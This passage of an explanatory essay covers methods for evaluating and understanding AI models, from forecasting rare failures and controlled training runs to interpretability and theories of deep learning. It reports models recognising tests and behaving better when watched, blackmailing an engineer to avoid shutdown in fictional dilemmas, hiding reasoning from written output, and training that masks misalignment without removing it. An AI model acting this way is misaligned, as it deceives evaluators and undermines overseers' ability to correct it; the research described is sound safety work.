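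Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast behaviours, such as helping users make dangerous chemicals, across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The forecasts depend on the later requests being of the same kind as the earlier ones. Testers must also specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Tests that a model can recognise

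Unlike most laboratory animals, a language model can sometimes recognise that it is in an experiment, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about AI tests. When Anthropic ran a set of existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

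Anthropic's researchers investigated this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept in the network's internal activity. Experimenters can add or subtract it while the network runs. When they subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this as only a partial correction, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. Subtracting the vector might also have disturbed other things in the network. The result is therefore better evidence that the 0% figure was misleading than that the true rate is 8%.

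Training can also spoil a test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the wrong action. Its misalignment rate on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

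But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

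In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. Three million tokens of this data reduced misalignment on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas had, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. A low misalignment score is therefore more convincing if the model's training did not resemble the test.

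### Training runs that vary one factor

Tests on a finished model can show that it would blackmail someone, but they can't show which part of its training is responsible. To find out, researchers train two models in the same way except for one factor and compare them.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary conversation, whereas in the tests the model could use software tools to act on its own. It might therefore have fallen back on patterns of AI behaviour learned from its original training text, which included science fiction.

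To test the last explanation, they took a model that had completed only its first stage of training and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary conversations. This model was less misaligned on the tests than one trained without the stories, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. In a larger experiment, stories combined with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Misalignment also kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which counts against the first two explanations.

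The same approach can identify which step of a procedure matters. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each user's request and revised it, then answered the request and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution. Skipping the request revisions raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the answer rewrites raised it to 19%.

This is good evidence that the rewriting reduced misalignment in this model. It doesn't establish why, because rewriting an answer can change its reasoning, tone and length at once. Length alone can mislead researchers, as it did at first in *An Emergent Mirage*. Researchers can rule out other explanations one at a time. For example, Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons with 8,000 conversations in every dataset, to check that dataset size did not explain the differences, and got similar results.

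Cost is the other limitation, because a developer can't afford to train a leading model from scratch dozens of times. Most controlled experiments therefore use small models or change only the last stages of training, and researchers must partly guess whether a result will carry over to the next full-sized model.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs can also differ by chance, as the work on random seeds showed. If a researcher trains one model with a new method and one without it, the difference between them may come only from their seeds.

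The arithmetic of testing also applies to training runs, but the samples are much smaller. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and all ten learned to continue a repeated sequence. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. If a skill appears in six runs out of ten, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 26% to 88%. Ten runs can therefore show that luck matters a great deal, but they are too few to measure how much it matters.

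Nguyen distinguishes between getting statistically similar numbers when repeating an experiment and reaching the same conclusion when changing the set-up. Running an experiment with several random seeds helps with the first. The second is harder, and conclusions about which training method or network design is best have often changed when researchers tested a wider range of settings.

Repeated runs also give information about a training method rather than a particular model. If 2% of runs with some method produce a deceptive model, a developer who has already trained one model still has to examine it to find out whether it is deceptive.

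### Measurement and intervention inside the network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. Researchers can measure its internal activity and look for patterns that accompany a behaviour, or they can change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Measurements can show that a piece of information is present in the network, but researchers have to change the activity to show that the network uses it.

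*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model. One learns to turn a list of activity values into a short description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the values. Both are trained to make the reconstructed values close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

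The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code or include false statements that help with the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked the important ones by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but wrote nothing that showed it.

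Researchers can also work with single units, or neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activated them and how they affected the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Changing the neurons' activity steered a model's behaviour about as well as specially trained methods did.

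Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Judging from the networks' internals, most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, although such models do badly on questions about the subject. A test of behaviour can't easily distinguish a model that has forgotten something from one that no longer reveals it, and the difference matters if someone later finds a way to recover the knowledge.

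The results of interventions can also be hard to interpret. Blocking a signal may change a behaviour because the network was using that signal, or because the change put the network into a state it never normally enters. Nguyen adds that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing it. An explanation is more credible when someone uses it to predict the result of an intervention before anyone tries it.

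### The case for a mechanics of learning

All these methods are ways of managing without a theory that predicts what training will produce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is starting to form, and calls it "learning mechanics". The first author is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon. The paper points out that nothing in training is hidden. Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations, but the designers of a network write down its equations of motion themselves and can record every weight at every step. The obstacle is that the equations describe an enormous number of interacting quantities.

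They offer five kinds of evidence. One is that some simplified networks have exact solutions. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so that its output for an input of 1 is their product, *u*, and the correct output is *s*. If the weights start out equal and the learning rate is small, *u* grows at a rate of

2*u*(*s* − *u*).

At first *u* grows slowly because it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches *s*. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and *u* starts at 0.001, it reaches half of *s* after 1.33 units of time when *s* is 3, and after 3.45 units when *s* is 1. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, for suitable data and starting weights, many separate equations like this one describe the training of a larger network of this type, with one equation for each pattern in the data. The network therefore learns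 the strongest patterns first, and it learns each one fairly suddenly although the equation is smooth.

A related approach is to imagine a network with infinitely many units in each layer. Researchers can then describe the whole population of units without following each one, as physicists do with the molecules of a gas. There are two kinds of limit, depending on how the designer scales the starting weights. In the "lazy" limit, each weight barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The mathematics is easy, but the network never changes how it represents its inputs internally. In the "rich" limit, the network does change these representations, which is closer to how useful networks learn.

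Their third kind of evidence consists of simple laws that people discovered by measurement, as Kepler did with the planets. Scaling laws are the best-known example. Another example concerns sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss ½*hw*², where *h* is the sharpness, each training step multiplies *w* by 1 − *ηh*. If the learning rate *η* is 0.1 and *h* is 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so *w* jumps from side to side but shrinks. If *h* is 21, the multiplier is −1.1 and the jumps grow. The jumps start to grow when *h* passes 2/*η*, which is 20 here. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the examples at each step, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/*η* and then stay there. Theorists can explain that it stays there because the jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why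 it rises in realistic networks.

Theory has also helped developers choose settings. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider. But if the designer adjusts the starting weights and learning rates according to the theory of infinitely wide networks, the best setting stays nearly the same. Developers can then find it with less computation on a small model and use it for a large one.

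The last kind of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models. If many systems behave in the same way, a simple explanation may cover them all. Jamie Simon and colleagues acknowledge, however, that recent work found that the similarity between language and vision models depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

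### Answers to sceptics

Some people object that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Jamie Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other major sciences also took decades to develop. They agree that a full theory of a language model is a long way off, but say partial theories are already useful, as the method for choosing learning rates shows.

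Another objection is that such theories are too detailed to explain what people care about, such as a model's goals or personality. Proponents reply that researchers can study networks at several levels, as they do living things. Learning mechanics would be the physics, interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities and character the psychology. This is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because a successful physics of learning might predict a model's average error and still not predict whether fine-tuning on insecure code will make it recommend hiring a hitman.

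Some sceptics say that we need a theory of data instead, and Jamie Simon and colleagues reply that we need both. Some sceptics also expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to do this suddenly and alone, and argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves. Their forecast, made in April 2026, seven months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, looks less safe now, but their argument about oversight doesn't depend on who finds the theory.

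### Nguyen's more cautious view

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also starts from the fact that networks consist entirely of mathematics and code. Theory should therefore match reality unusually well, but complexity gets in the way, and Nguyen judges that theory can still predict very little. Researchers seldom derive a prediction and then test it. They usually start with a result they can reproduce, change things, and see what happens, so most successful results come from exploration.

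Most regularities found in neural networks hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that makes a stone fall also keeps the Moon in orbit. Nguyen accepts two important exceptions, the theory of very wide networks and scaling laws, and mentions learning mechanics as the possible start of something larger. Nguyen also points out that researchers often don't know where to look for an explanation. A biologist usually knows whether a question is about molecules, cells or whole animals, but a network's odd behaviour might come from single neurons, the interaction of its layers, the training procedure, the data, or several of these together.

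The two papers disagree more about the future than about the present. Jamie Simon and colleagues write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They also say that no theory can reliably calculate the exponents of a scaling law from the data and the network's design. At present developers have to measure the exponents, just as Scherr had to measure how long users spent thinking. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve this problem in the next decade, and whether that happens would be a fair test of their optimism.

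Engineers can build reliable things without a full theory, and doctors use treatments they only partly understand. But in aeronautics, Nguyen notes, engineers combine testing with well-understood theoretical limits on what an aircraft can do. In AI, people often rely on testing in place of such understanding. Weaknesses in the tests are then more serious, because testers may have no theory they can use to find what they missed.

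### How far inspection has got

In 1975, Newell and Simon were confident that a designer could find a program's flaw by running the program a few times and then inspecting it. Many interpretability researchers long hoped to do something similar with trained networks. Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

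One reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The need for practical methods has also become more urgent. Lindsey writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also misbehaved in ways that affected real people and computer systems, and investigators need to know why. The team now helps monitor models in use with methods that turn their internal activity into text, though it does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

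Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the more hopeful working hypothesis that networks were never as tangled as researchers thought. Many neurons seemed to detect several unrelated things, such as one in an early image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained this as networks packing unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, so they trained a second network to separate the concepts. Cammarata argues that most of the apparent tangle came from poor network designs and weak tools, and that many odd combinations make sense given their history. For example, one neuron first detected the sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

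In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A 2023 project had found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model understandable, even by a generous measure. The new estimate depends on how weak a response must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figure.

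Even if the hypothesis is right, a list of what every neuron does would not predict what the network will do, just as the rule of the Game of Life does not predict what a pattern will become. That list would still be more useful than a list of weights, because it would help researchers choose which experiments to try.

Newell and Simon saw no need to make 100 copies of a faulty program, because its designer knew what each part was for and could usually recognise the faulty one. Making copies is often useful for studying trained networks, however. Zhao and colleagues had all the code and weights of their small transformers, but they still needed hundreds of training runs to identify the role of chance.
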